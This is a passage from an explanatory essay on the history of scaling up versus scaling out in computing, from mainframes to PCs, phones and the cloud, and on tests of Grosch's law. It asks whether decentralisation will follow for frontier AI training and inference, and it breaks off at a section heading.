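# Scale-up versus scale-out in the history of computing, and whether the pattern applies to frontier AI

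## What do "scale up" and "scale out" mean?

Computing began on a few large machines and spread to many small ones. The mainframe, a central computer that a whole organisation shared, gave way to minicomputers, personal computers and phones, though much of the work has since moved back to central data centres. A common claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) is now at its own mainframe stage and will spread to smaller machines as computing did. The public policy scholar Ahn (2026) writes in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, "Today's AI resembles the mainframe phase of that earlier era." In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, the AI researcher Karpathy compares the current stage of AI to computing in the 1960s. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) forecasts the same shift to smaller machines in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*.

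Companies train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, in very large data centres. Most people use these models over a network, much as office workers once used a mainframe through a terminal. But "disperse" can mean several things, and engineers have had separate words for some of them since the 1990s.

### Replacing a machine and adding machines

*Scalability Terminology* (Devlin, Gray and colleagues, 1999) set out a vocabulary for people who ran large websites. A site scales up when its operator replaces servers (computers that answer requests from other computers) with larger ones. It scales out when the operator adds more servers. The paper's glossary defines scaling up slightly differently, as adding processors, disks or network cards to an existing machine. Under both definitions, scaling up gives the operator a bigger machine without increasing the number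 of machines.

Suppose a small online shop runs on one server that can handle 100 page requests a second, and one December demand reaches 400. The owner scales up by moving the software and customer records to a server four times as fast, without changing anything else. A year later demand reaches 2,000, and the owner can't find a single machine that is both fast enough and affordable. The owner then scales out by adding more ordinary servers, each with a copy of the shop's software and data, and putting a load balancer (a device or program that distributes requests) in front of them.

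Devlin and colleagues call such copies clones. If one clone fails, the others carry on, perhaps more slowly, whereas a shop with a single server would go offline if that server failed. Cloning suits only part of the shop's work, though. Any clone can show a customer the page for a winter coat, because showing a page changes nothing. But a sale changes the stock count, and every clone has to record the change, so twenty clones can record no more sales per second than one. Two clones may also sell the same last coat if their stock counts aren't kept in sync.

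The usual remedy is to partition the data, so that each server keeps the records of different customers and each request goes to the server with the right records. Adding servers then increases capacity for writing as well as reading. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of servers only if each request touches few partitions, because a request that touches many requires the servers to communicate. How far a system can usefully scale out therefore depends on how much of its work can be split into parts that servers can handle independently.

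The definition doesn't require the added machines to be small or cheap, so an operator can scale out with mainframes. Devlin and colleagues considered the right building block for a large site, with candidates ranging from an IBM mainframe to thin rack-mounted servers. They favoured commodity hardware (mass-produced parts sold to many buyers), but they reported a heated debate and granted that large servers make a site easier to manage because there are fewer of them.

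### How a system is built, and who holds it

The phrase "large gives way to small" conflates two questions. The first is whether a system consists of one big machine or many smaller ones. The second is who controls the system and where it is located.

A system can be built from many small machines and still have a single owner. Each of Google's clusters in the early 2000s had a few thousand machines much like mid-range desktop PCs, according to *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003). This construction was very different from a mainframe's, yet each cluster was a single installation, and the search engine's users controlled no part of it. Google ran several clusters around the world and owned them all.

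Managers ran into the same ambiguity long before the web. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, reviewed nearly twenty years of argument inside organisations over whether to keep computing in one place, and separated three things that the word "centralised" can describe:

- control, or who makes the decisions;
- physical location, or where the equipment and operations are;
- function, or where an activity sits in the organisation's structure (one accounting office for the whole firm, say, or one in each division).

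The two sides in that argument were often talking about different items on the list. Supporters of central computing mostly argued about location and function, mainly on the grounds of economies of scale, meaning that output grows faster than cost as an installation gets larger. Supporters of dispersal talked about access and control. They feared that whichever department ran the computer would dominate its use and subordinate everyone else. Small, inexpensive computers made dispersal affordable, or at least allowed departments to claim that it was. There was still no agreement on who should decide what the computers were for, and King judged control to be the most important issue.

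The gap between how a system is built and who controls it is wider still on the internet. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham's memo for engineers who design internet protocols, defines centralisation as the ability of a single entity or small group to observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the network. Engineers spread a service over many components so that the failure of one machine or cable doesn't bring it down, but Nottingham points out that this may do nothing to prevent centralised control. A big cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, keeps spare capacity in case any one part fails, but generally still runs everything on a single body of code under one administration. Efforts to decentralise often move the centralisation somewhere else, for example from the machines to the body that governs them.

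"Centralised" therefore needs a fixed meaning, because it can mean either located in few places or controlled by few owners. An operator can scale a system out to any number of machines and still keep it centralised in both senses.

### The computing behind an AI model

Applying these distinctions to AI requires some knowledge of what the machines compute. An AI model of the relevant kind is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The model takes in text as numbers, combines those numbers with the weights by multiplication and addition, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As Karpathy describes it, developers assemble the data and run an optimiser, a program that finds the weights, rather than writing the weights by hand.

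That search is training, the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. It relies on the gradient, the computed direction in which to change each parameter to reduce error. Consider a toy model with a single parameter *w*, which predicts an output by multiplying the input by *w*. Suppose *w* is 2, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The model predicts 4, and the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to *w*:

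2 × input × (prediction − correct output) = 2 × 2 × (4 − 6) = −8

The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. The optimiser moves *w* in the opposite direction to the slope, by a small fraction (here 0.05) of the slope's size, so *w* becomes 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4. The prediction rises to 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large model repeats this step many times over trillions of tokens and adjusts all the parameters together, using a gradient with one number for each parameter.

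Inference means running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. Karpathy compares the cost of training to that of building an electricity grid, and the cost of inference to that of supplying power through it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for hardware standards by independent researchers, likewise distinguishes training, which developers do once for each version of a model, from inference, which recurs with every query. It also makes the disputed claim that training is "irreducibly centralized".

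Engineers measure the computation for both training and running a model in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. A model that uses all its parameters for every token needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires computing the gradient, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter, for a total of about 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so about 30 billion such answers would take as much computation as training.

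This work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their speed is measured in FLOP per second. One accelerator that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 190 years for the training run above. Ten thousand of them would need a week, if dividing the work took no extra time.

Dividing it does cost something, and the shop helps to show why. In the simplest arrangement each accelerator, or group of accelerators, holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The copies must then combine their gradients before they change any parameters, or they would drift apart. Training in this form resembles the stock count, where every copy has to take in every change. Inference is closer to the product pages: the machines only read the weights, and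 one user's question has nothing to do with another's. (The likeness is imperfect. A large model may not fit in the memory of one accelerator, and the several that share it must then exchange numbers for every token.)

The time such exchanges take depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. At two bytes per number, a full gradient for 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in 4 seconds, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost four and a half hours. Latency is the delay before even the shortest message arrives. Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 5 milliseconds each way, and extra bandwidth does not reduce that delay.

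Many companies keep their models' weights private and offer the models as a hosted service, in which the company's machines receive the user's question and send back an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, though some are far too big for a laptop.

### Five separate shifts

The forecast that AI will go the way of the mainframe breaks into five shifts, any of which could happen without the others.

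- Machines: from one large machine to many ordinary ones. This is scaling out in the strict sense, and it could run its full course inside a single building.
- Sites: from one site to many sites of one owner. Web companies have long kept copies of a whole site in distant places, an arrangement that Devlin and colleagues call a geoplex. Multi-site training asks for more than copies, because one organisation trains one model across several of its data centres and the sites have to exchange results as they go.
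- Owners: from one owner to many owners pooling hardware. In internet training, separate owners train one model together over ordinary internet connections. The model itself could be as large as any other.
- Models: from one large model to many small ones. A company could replace its largest model with a thousand specialised ones and keep them all in the same data centre.
- Devices: from a hosted service to the user's own device. Local inference means running a model on hardware that its user owns, such as a phone, laptop or desktop. The user may still depend on a single company for the weights.

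People who make the mainframe comparison seldom mean all five. Ahn expects everyday use of AI to move to personal devices, but says individuals will not train large models on their phones. In this view, training the most advanced models stays centralised. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that training may happen in quite different places from inference. A capable laptop model is therefore evidence that AI is decentralising in terms of devices, and perhaps models, but not in terms of who trains them.

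The standard of success also differs between personal devices and pooled hardware. A laptop can succeed without outperforming a data centre. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) argues that work moved from mainframes to personal computers once the smaller machines could meet users' needs within their power limits, while mainframes were still faster. "Good enough" is a harder standard to use when owners pool hardware to train a frontier model, because a frontier model is by definition among the most capable in existence and the level required keeps rising.

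The following sections therefore test each shift separately. For machines, the test is the hardware that developers buy and how they connect it. For sites and owners, it is how much data has to cross slow or distant links during training, though pooling among owners also depends on getting strangers to cooperate. The test for models is whether capability still rises with size. For devices, it is how much of what people ask of AI can be handled on a personal computer or phone.

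## How did computing move from mainframes to phones, and partly back?

The first computers sold commercially, in the early 1950s, were mainframes. They filled rooms and cost so much that their owners tried never to leave them idle, so staff ran programs in batches. A user handed in a stack of punched cards, and operators ran the jobs one after another. The user came back hours later for a printout, so one mistyped card could waste a day.

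According to Tom's Hardware's *A Complete History Of Mainframe Computing*, IBM's 7030, known as Stretch, was the world's fastest computer when it appeared in 1961, and it cost $7.78 million even after a price cut. In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of six mainframes that could run the same software, though the fastest had about fifty times the performance of the slowest. Customers ordered more than 1,100 in the first month. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964) estimated that probably more than 20,000 computers were then in use in the United States.

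### Time-sharing and the forecast of a computer utility

Batch processing saved computer time but made users wait. Time-sharing shortened the wait by giving each of many users a brief turn in quick succession, so that everyone at a terminal got answers almost as if they had the machine to themselves. At Project MAC, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 30 people could use one large computer at once, according to *Scientific American*'s issue *Information* (1966).

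Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, concluded that computing could become a utility like electricity. Shops would check a customer's credit instantly through a terminal, investors would trade on a computerised exchange, and households would order from catalogues at home. The "information utility" would need so much capital that it would probably be either a regulated monopoly or an industry led by one or two giant firms. In *The Computer Utility and the Community*, Fano (1967) grouped time-sharing with inventions that had already changed daily life, such as power tools. The idea appealed partly because of Grosch's law, the belief that a big computer did each calculation more cheaply than a small one.

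Greenberger reported two problems with sharing. Supervising users' programs and moving them around in memory could raise the real cost to several times a simple estimate, and long jobs had to wait when demand was heavy. He expected better machines to solve both. Some companies sold time-sharing over telephone lines in the following years, but no utility appeared on the scale he had envisioned. Computers became cheap enough for a department, and later a person, to own.

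### Minicomputers, PCs and phones

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) released the PDP-8 in 1965 at $18,000. It was a poor computer by mainframe standards, managing only 35,000 additions a second. Each instruction had just 7 bits for a memory address, so it could directly address only 128 locations and needed slower methods to reach the rest. But the PDP-8 didn't need a special air-conditioned room, and many of its buyers were companies that could not afford even the smallest System/360. Gordon Bell, who designed computers at DEC, writes in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008) that the designers of these "minicomputers" mostly meant them to be built into other equipment. DEC sold more than 50,000 PDP-8s, according to Tom's Hardware, and became the second-largest computer company in the world. IBM hardly suffered, since DEC was selling to people IBM had not served,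 and System/360 was still selling well six years after its announcement.

The next step was to put a whole processor on one chip, and Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran a desk calculator. By 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair, a kit computer, and in 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack brought out machines for the home and classroom that sold in the tens of millions. These had at most 64 kilobytes of memory and were no use for running a company's payroll. People bought them with their own money, for their own purposes. In 1979 the spreadsheet VisiCalc gave office workers a reason to want one. A manager could change one figure in a budget and watch the totals change, without submitting a job to the computer department.

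IBM introduced its own personal computer (PC) in 1981, and hundreds of companies copied the design. Its processor could address only one megabyte of memory, and Bell thinks this limit held the PC back by a decade. Engineers who needed more memory bought workstations, more expensive desktop machines whose processors could in principle address 4 gigabytes. The PC eliminated nearly all of the dozens of firms that made workstations, because PC makers produced in enormous volume and their machines eventually had "sufficient power and pixels" for the same work.

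Companies also began to connect their PCs in client-server systems, in which the PC, or client, handles the screen and some of the processing and gets data from a shared server. By Bell's dating, servers with several microprocessors took over the minicomputer's remaining jobs around 1990 and displaced mainframes around 1995. The minicomputer did die out, but mainframes were only partly displaced. IBM rebuilt its mainframes around the newer type of chip and continued to sell them, and its customers could keep software they had spent decades writing.

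Customers still buy mainframes. IBM's mainframe revenue rose 61% in the third quarter of 2025, after the launch of a new model, to its highest third-quarter level in nearly two decades, according to CRN Asia's *IBM*. A year later it fell 20%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026). Combined, the two changes put it about 29% above its level in the third quarter of 2024.

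Like the PC, the smartphone started at the low end of computing. Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, had a small screen, no physical keyboard and far less memory than a laptop. A few months later, Bell noted that most people used their PCs mainly for email and web browsing, which a phone could handle, and that perhaps four billion people had no PC. For most of them, the phone would be their first computer. PCs have survived too, on the desks of people whose work needs a large screen and a keyboard.

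### How well does Bell's law fit?

Bell first publicly stated this sequence as a rule long before the iPhone, in 1970 according to All About Circuits and in 1972 according to Asian Scientist's *An Exemplary Engineer* (2017). Under Bell's law, a new, cheaper class of computer forms roughly every decade around a new programming platform, network and interface, and creates a new industry. A class is a group of computers in one price range that share a programming environment and a way of communicating with people and other machines.

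Bell's 2008 restatement traces the pattern to the steady increase in the number of transistors that manufacturers can fit on a chip. Designers can use the extra transistors in three ways:

- They can hold the price and raise the performance. Over the decade after 2007, Asian Scientist reports, phones' processor speed quadrupled and their memory grew twentyfold without the phones costing much more.
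- They can hold the performance and cut the price, which produces a new "minimal" computer such as the PDP-8.
- They can build the largest computer of the day, whatever it costs.

In Bell's view, a class of computers dies out when its users switch to a cheaper, faster-improving class that meets their needs.

The record fits the direction of Bell's law better than its timing. Mainframes went on sale in the early 1950s, minicomputers took off in 1965 and personal computers arrived with the Altair in 1975, at intervals of 10 to 15 years. The smartphone came 32 years after the Altair. Bell fills the gap with pocket organisers, early mobile phones and other devices, but the law is hard to refute because he can decide afterwards what counts as a class. The workstation also fits poorly, because it was a new class that cost more than the PCs of its time. Bell's candidate for the class after the phone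 was the wireless sensor network, made of tiny devices that report on their surroundings. Such sensors are now common but have not replaced phones.

Bell's third path also suggests that the law does not predict the disappearance of large computers. The largest computers keep growing even as the cheapest get smaller, and in the same article Bell expected single clusters of a million processors by 2010, limited in size only by customers' budgets.

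### Christensen's explanation and its critics

Bell's explanation of why computer classes die comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, whose 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* is about why well-run companies fail. Successful firms listen to their best customers and keep improving their products for them, until the products are better than most customers need. Meanwhile a newcomer sells a cheaper, worse product to people the established firms have ignored. That product improves until it is good enough for the mainstream, and the established firms lose their market. Christensen called this disruptive innovation, and a standard example is the PC taking business from the mainframe.

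Suppose a firm needs 100 units of computing for its accounts this year, and the need grows by 10% a year. A mainframe supplies 200 units and a small computer supplies 50, and both improve by 30% a year. After five years the firm needs about 161 units, while the small computer supplies 186 and the mainframe 743. The small computer is still a quarter as fast as the mainframe, but the firm has no reason to pay for the difference. This depends on the need growing more slowly than performance, because if the need also grew by 30% a year, the small computer would never meet it.

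The PC's victory over the workstation fits this account well. The minicomputer's early success fits less well, since most PDP-8 buyers had no mainframe and did not have to wait for mainframes to become better than they needed. IBM's role also fits poorly with a theory about established firms missing the next market, since IBM was the leading mainframe maker and launched the PC that other companies copied.

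In *The Disruption Machine*, the historian Lepore (2014) attacked the evidence for the theory as a whole. She argued that a theory meant to explain the past and predict the future needs reliable historical evidence, and that Christensen had only handpicked case studies. Some of those cases look different on a second reading. For example, the disk-drive maker Seagate survived its supposed disruption, according to Slate's (2014) summary of her article. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, she also accused the theory's advocates of circular reasoning, because they treat an established company's failure as proof that it did not disrupt itself and say that a successful one has merely not failed yet. Slate's Will Oremus objected that Lepore had cherry-picked her counterexamples too (EdSurge, 2014). Christensen's co-author Michael Raynor, in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, complained that critics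 like Lepore wanted to discredit the theory rather than correct it.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King (not the King who reviewed the centralisation debate) and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory by surveying experts on all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) gives the number of experts as 82, more than half of them academics and the rest authors of industry histories, financial analysts and people from the industries. The journal's own summary, *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, gives 79. The survey asked, for example, whether products had been improving faster than most customers could absorb, and whether leading firms had "floundered", meaning lost significant market share. Where experts on a case disagreed, the researchers counted the answer that favoured Christensen.

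Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results:

| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 |
| The improvement outran customers' needs | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

An article on Digitopoly called the test too literal. It argued that the theory concerns firms that are improving their products, so the other 24 cases should be excluded, and that a firm can lose its market to a cheaper rival without having overshot anyone's needs. It also called for a stricter measure of failure than floundering. One of the study's two authors replied beneath the article that overshoot is essential because it creates the opening for the newcomer, and that no test could favour the theory more than one using a sample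 Christensen had chosen himself.

The reply is persuasive that a firm can fail without overshoot. But anyone who forecasts that a smaller computer will take over once it is good enough assumes that needs grow more slowly than performance, and the experts saw that in only 17 of 77 well-known cases. King and Baatartogtokh accept that disruption of Christensen's kind happens, but they consider it rare and attribute the troubles of the firms in the seven matching cases to other causes, such as old commitments and changes in economies of scale.

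### The return to central data centres

People who compare today's AI to the mainframe, as Ahn and Tunguz do, have the spread of the PC in mind. But from the 1990s, much of the work began to move back to central servers. The web let a PC display pages that a distant server stored or generated, and mail, shopping and search soon worked this way. In 2006 Amazon began renting out servers over the internet to anyone with a credit card. *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust and colleagues, 2010) calls the hardware and software of such a data centre a cloud, and the service it sells to the public "utility computing", a phrase revived from the 1960s.

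Renting saved money because companies left much of their own equipment idle. Carr (2005), in *The End of Corporate Computing*, cites a study of six corporate data centres where most of the 1,000 servers used 10% to 35% of their processing power, and an IBM estimate of 5% for desktop computers. Pooling reduces this waste. If one firm needs 100 servers by day and 20 by night, and another needs the reverse, they must buy 200 if each has its own, but only 120 if they share. Large sites also need fewer staff per machine. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre but about 140 in a medium-sized one, according to figures in Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010), *Cloud Computing and Electricity*.

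When Carr republished his article in 2015, Amazon's cloud business was earning $8 billion a year, and its revenue had nearly doubled in twelve months. Phones had strengthened the trend. In 2008, Bell expected phones to replace PCs while "large central stores" kept users' photos, music and video. Carr wrote that by 2015 a device that lost its connection was "pretty much useless".

### The comparison with electricity

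Carr had predicted this return by comparing computing with electric power. He expected companies to give up their own data centres as factories had given up their own generators. Early factories made their own electricity because direct current could travel only about a mile and the small central stations charged high prices. By 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and 3,600 central stations. Engineers then developed large turbines, which made power more cheaply, and alternating current, which carried it further. Samuel Insull, who ran a Chicago power company, saw that a utility with many customers could use its generators more fully than any one factory could. Utilities' share of American electricity production rose from 40% in 1907 to 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930. Small workshops that could not afford generators joined first, and the big manufacturers followed.

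The comparison explains the economics of pooling well, and Carr used it to forecast the cloud's growth accurately. It was less accurate in predicting that companies would give up their own computers. Soon after Carr's article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finishing Off IT* reported that some companies were bringing computing tasks back in-house. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of Intel, which was merging more than 100 data centres into about 10 of its own. Most of its servers did engineering work and ran at 90% of capacity, so moving to the cloud would have eliminated little idle time.

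They also list ways in which data differs from current. One unit of electricity is as good as another, so a factory can change supplier without changing its motors, but a company that moves between clouds may have to rebuild its software. Data can also contain trade secrets, unlike current. Distance matters too. Financial firms put their computers next to the stock exchange because even light takes time to travel. Some work can't be spread over rented machines because its steps depend on one another. Greenberger had pointed out in 1964 that current flows one way, from the power station to the user, while computing is a dialogue in which each answer shapes the next request.

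Some of the differences favour centralisation. Carr notes that an electric motor has to be in the factory, but software can run in a remote data centre, so a utility can supply the application as well as the computing power to run it. In a 2015 reply to a reader, he added that easy exchange of information is valuable in itself. Rooftop solar panels can replace current from the grid, but a social network that ran on one person's computer would be of little use.

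The factory comparison also has no equivalent of the phone. A factory that joined the electric grid could scrap its generator, but the cloud's customers still carry a computer everywhere and replace it every few years with a faster one.

### What moved outward and what moved back

Interactive work moved from central machines to personal devices and mostly stayed there. Typing, scrolling, drawing on the screen and taking photographs all need a response within a fraction of a second, many times a minute. Time-sharing could provide this, but with heavy overhead. A processor that serves one person responds with no queue or network delay, and it is cheap enough to sit idle most of the day.

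Storage moved back to servers largely because people came to own several devices and to lose or break them. A photograph on a server can be opened from a phone, a laptop or a replacement phone. The case for moving shared data was stronger, because a group needs one authoritative version of a document, a bank balance or a seat map. VisiCalc users kept spreadsheets on their own disks and exchanged copies with colleagues. With an online spreadsheet today, the phone or PC displays the cells and accepts typing, while a server stores the file and merges everyone's changes.

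Heavy computation moved back to central machines because most people need it only in bursts. A web search takes a moment, but it consults an index of billions of pages, far too large for a phone. Owning the machines that do this would make no sense for a single user, but millions of users sharing them can keep them busy. The network delay is tolerable because the user sends one short question and gets one short answer.

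Control over computing split in the same way. People choose and own their phones, but three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run much of the computing the phones depend on. Greenberger's guess was slightly lower, at one or two giant firms.

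## Were big computers cheaper per calculation?

The computer utility that Greenberger expected in the 1960s made economic sense only if one large computer did each calculation more cheaply than many small ones. Herbert Grosch, a former IBM scientist, had expressed that belief as a formula in 1953, in a passage Derek Jones quotes in *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025). Grosch reckoned that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while the big machines of the day did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. From this he drew a rule that savings grow only as the square root of the increase in speed, so a machine has to be a hundred times as fast to do a calculation ten times as cheaply.

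His own figures roughly fit the rule. The big machine was a hundred times cheaper per multiplication, so by the rule it should have been ten thousand times as fast. The desk calculator would then have done about 100 multiplications an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which is believable for a clerk who also had to write down the answers.

### The formula

Grosch's law is one case of a more general relationship between a computer's price, *C*, and its size, *S*, measured in calculations per second:

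*C* = *k* × *S*ᵃ

Here *k* reflects the technology of the time, and the exponent *a* determines whether larger machines are cheaper per calculation. Dividing the cost by *S* gives the cost per unit of speed, which is proportional to *S*ᵃ⁻¹. If *a* is below 1, this cost falls as machines get larger, so there are economies of scale. If *a* is 1, it stays the same, which economists call constant returns to scale. If *a* is above 1, it rises. Grosch's law is the case where *a* is 0.5, so speed rises as the square of price.

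Suppose a manufacturer sells one computer for $100,000 and another for $1 million. The table shows what the buyer of the larger one gets.

| Exponent *a* | Speed compared with the $100,000 machine | Cost per calculation compared with the $100,000 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | one tenth |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 6.8 times | 47% higher |

If *a* is 0.5, ten departments with $100,000 each should pool their money, because one shared machine can do ten times as much computing as ten separate ones combined. If *a* is 1.2, they should buy separate machines, provided their work can be divided.

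The law was also an argument against scaling out. In 1967 the IBM engineer Amdahl argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that doubling the hardware in a single processor should quadruple its performance. Two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the extra switching, but would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other. Amdahl admitted that engineers would still have to work out how to use the extra hardware in the single processor.

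### Tests on the machines of the 1950s and 1960s

Grosch had little data. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a column in Computerwoche, he recalled plotting his first points on scrap paper about 25 years earlier, in 1949 or 1950. The points covered log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and ENIAC, an early electronic computer. He called the costs of the one-off machines "the wildest kind of guesswork".

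Kenneth Knight of Stanford made the first thorough test of Grosch's law, which predicts that a computer's performance rises as the square of its price. He collected figures on 225 computers from 1944 to 1963, and later added 63 more from 1963 to 1967. For each, he combined about 30 characteristics, such as the time an addition took, into an estimate of operations per second, and compared this with how many seconds of computer time a dollar would rent. For the machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, he found that performance rose as price to the power 1.92 on scientific work and 2.18 on commercial work.

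These results look better than they should. *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers* (Musgrave, 1973) reports that Knight discarded machines that cost noticeably more than his formula predicted, treating them as overpriced, and published results only for the rest. In *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Jones refitted Knight's data and got an exponent of 2.38 for commercial work but 3.56 for scientific work, and could not find a way to bring the second figure down. For the machines of 1963 to 1967, Knight's exponents were 2.5 and 3.1, and Jones got about 2.9 for both. Jones concluded that Grosch's law had broken down by 1963, but an exponent above 2 makes large machines an even better bargain than Grosch claimed.

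Knight's method also assumed the same exponent for every year in a period. When Jones fitted each year separately in the 2025 analysis, the results were not close to Grosch's law, and he called Knight's early agreement with it a "lucky kick-start" for the research that followed. Knight's data are good evidence that large computers were cheaper per calculation in those years, but poor evidence that computing power rose as the exact square of cost.

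They are also evidence about prices, which need not follow the cost of making a computer. Grosch acknowledged that manufacturers had used his law to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling. In a 1966 study summarised by Musgrave, Solomon compared the monthly rents of five models in IBM's System/360 family with their speeds on four kinds of task. The exponent *a* was between 0.48 and 0.68, depending on the task, and the points lay almost perfectly on the line. But all five rents came from one company's price list, so the close fit may reflect IBM's pricing. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) thought that competition made deliberate pricing by performance less likely across the whole market, but accepted that it happened to some extent within a single manufacturer's range.

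### Tests after the minicomputer

By the late 1970s buyers could choose among mainframes, minicomputers and small business systems, and a single relation between price and performance no longer described the market well. In *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, Cale, Gremillion and McKenney (1979) called single measures such as Grosch's law so oversimplified as to be meaningless. They instead predicted prices from several hardware characteristics. This worked for larger general-purpose computers, whose market was stable, but poorly for small business computers, whose prices were still unsettled.

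Grosch argued that his law still held despite the minicomputer. In his column he conceded that a bare processor now cost practically nothing, but said it would run out of numbers to work on in less than a second. A useful system also needed disks, more memory, printers and software, and he wrote that once the buyer had paid for those, the law was "back in the saddle". His point about measurement was fair, because a study that counts only the processor will favour whichever machine has the least equipment around it. But Grosch gave no figures for complete systems.

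In *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985), Phillip Ein-Dor grouped computers by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A buyer choosing between two mainframes would therefore get more computing power per dollar from the larger one, but could not assume that a mainframe offered more per dollar than a minicomputer. A reply the next year, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found different exponents for different classes and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Accounting for whether a machine was made by IBM or compatible with IBM's also improved the reply's price predictions, another sign that prices depended on more than hardware.

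Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and found constant returns to scale, meaning that a large computer had no advantage per calculation. An economist objected in a letter to the same journal, *Grosch's Law* (1988), that Mendelson had assumed a true model with constant returns and then presented them as a finding, which made the result a "mere tautology". The objection has some force. Assuming constant returns is a legitimate way to show how faulty statistics could produce a false Grosch's law, but it can't establish that the real market had constant returns. *Computer hardware performance* (1989) provided better support, using both purchase and lease prices and finding no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985.

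Jones considers the public data after Knight too sparse for a reliable answer. Still, the later studies agree that Grosch's law no longer held for the market as a whole, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch* also dates its end to the mid-1980s.

Two decades later, larger servers were still cheaper per unit of performance in some product lines. *Enterprise computing* (Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond, 2005) compared server prices with speed at processing business transactions, separately for each manufacturer's series. At least two series had economies of scale, at least two had constant returns, and at least two had diseconomies. The most powerful servers had the largest percentage rise in price for each percentage gain in performance. Customers may still have had good reason to buy them, because purchase price is only part of a server's lifetime cost. A company whose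 records are hard to split across machines may also save more on software than the extra it spends on hardware.

### How the figures can mislead

Computers of every size have become cheaper over time, which is easy to confuse with a saving from size. Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance has improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people calculated by hand. Jones found in Knight's data for 1953 to 1961 that a dollar bought about 15% more time each year on a machine of a given speed.

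Comparing computers from different years can make technical progress look like an economy of scale. Suppose a company replaced a 1955 computer in 1961 with one that cost twice as much and ran 4.6 times as fast, a slightly larger gain than Grosch's law predicts. After six years of 15% annual improvement, a 1961 machine at the old price would already have been about 2.3 times as fast. Paying twice as much therefore only doubled the speed, which is constant returns. Such comparisons can also favour small machines. A phone outperforms a 1960s mainframe because technology has advanced, which doesn't show that phones calculate more cheaply than large computers of their own time.

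The other danger is statistical. Researchers usually estimate *a* by plotting the logarithm of price against the logarithm of speed and drawing the line that fits best. Speed is hard to measure, since a machine that is good at arithmetic may be slow at sorting records. Random errors in measured speed spread the points sideways and make the line flatter than it should be. In a large sample the fitted exponent comes to roughly

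true *a* × *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance (a measure of spread) of the machines' true speeds and *E* is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale.

In a market where *a* is really 1, large machines save nothing. Across the whole market, from the smallest computer to the largest, *V* might be 16 times *E*, and the fitted exponent would be 0.94, close to the true value. Among machines of similar size, *V* might only equal *E*. The fitted exponent would then be 0.5, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that Grosch's law held. This error could produce the pattern that Ein-Dor reported, in which the law held within classes but not between them. Whether it did depends on how he sorted the machines and how accurately he measured their power.

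Chance matters more in small samples, because one oddly priced computer at the end of the range can tilt the whole line. Averaging can also make a relationship look tighter than it is. Selwyn studied 1,039 US government computer installations but fitted his line to the averages of eight size groups. The line fits those averages almost perfectly, although running costs varied widely within groups.

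### Why the advantage ended

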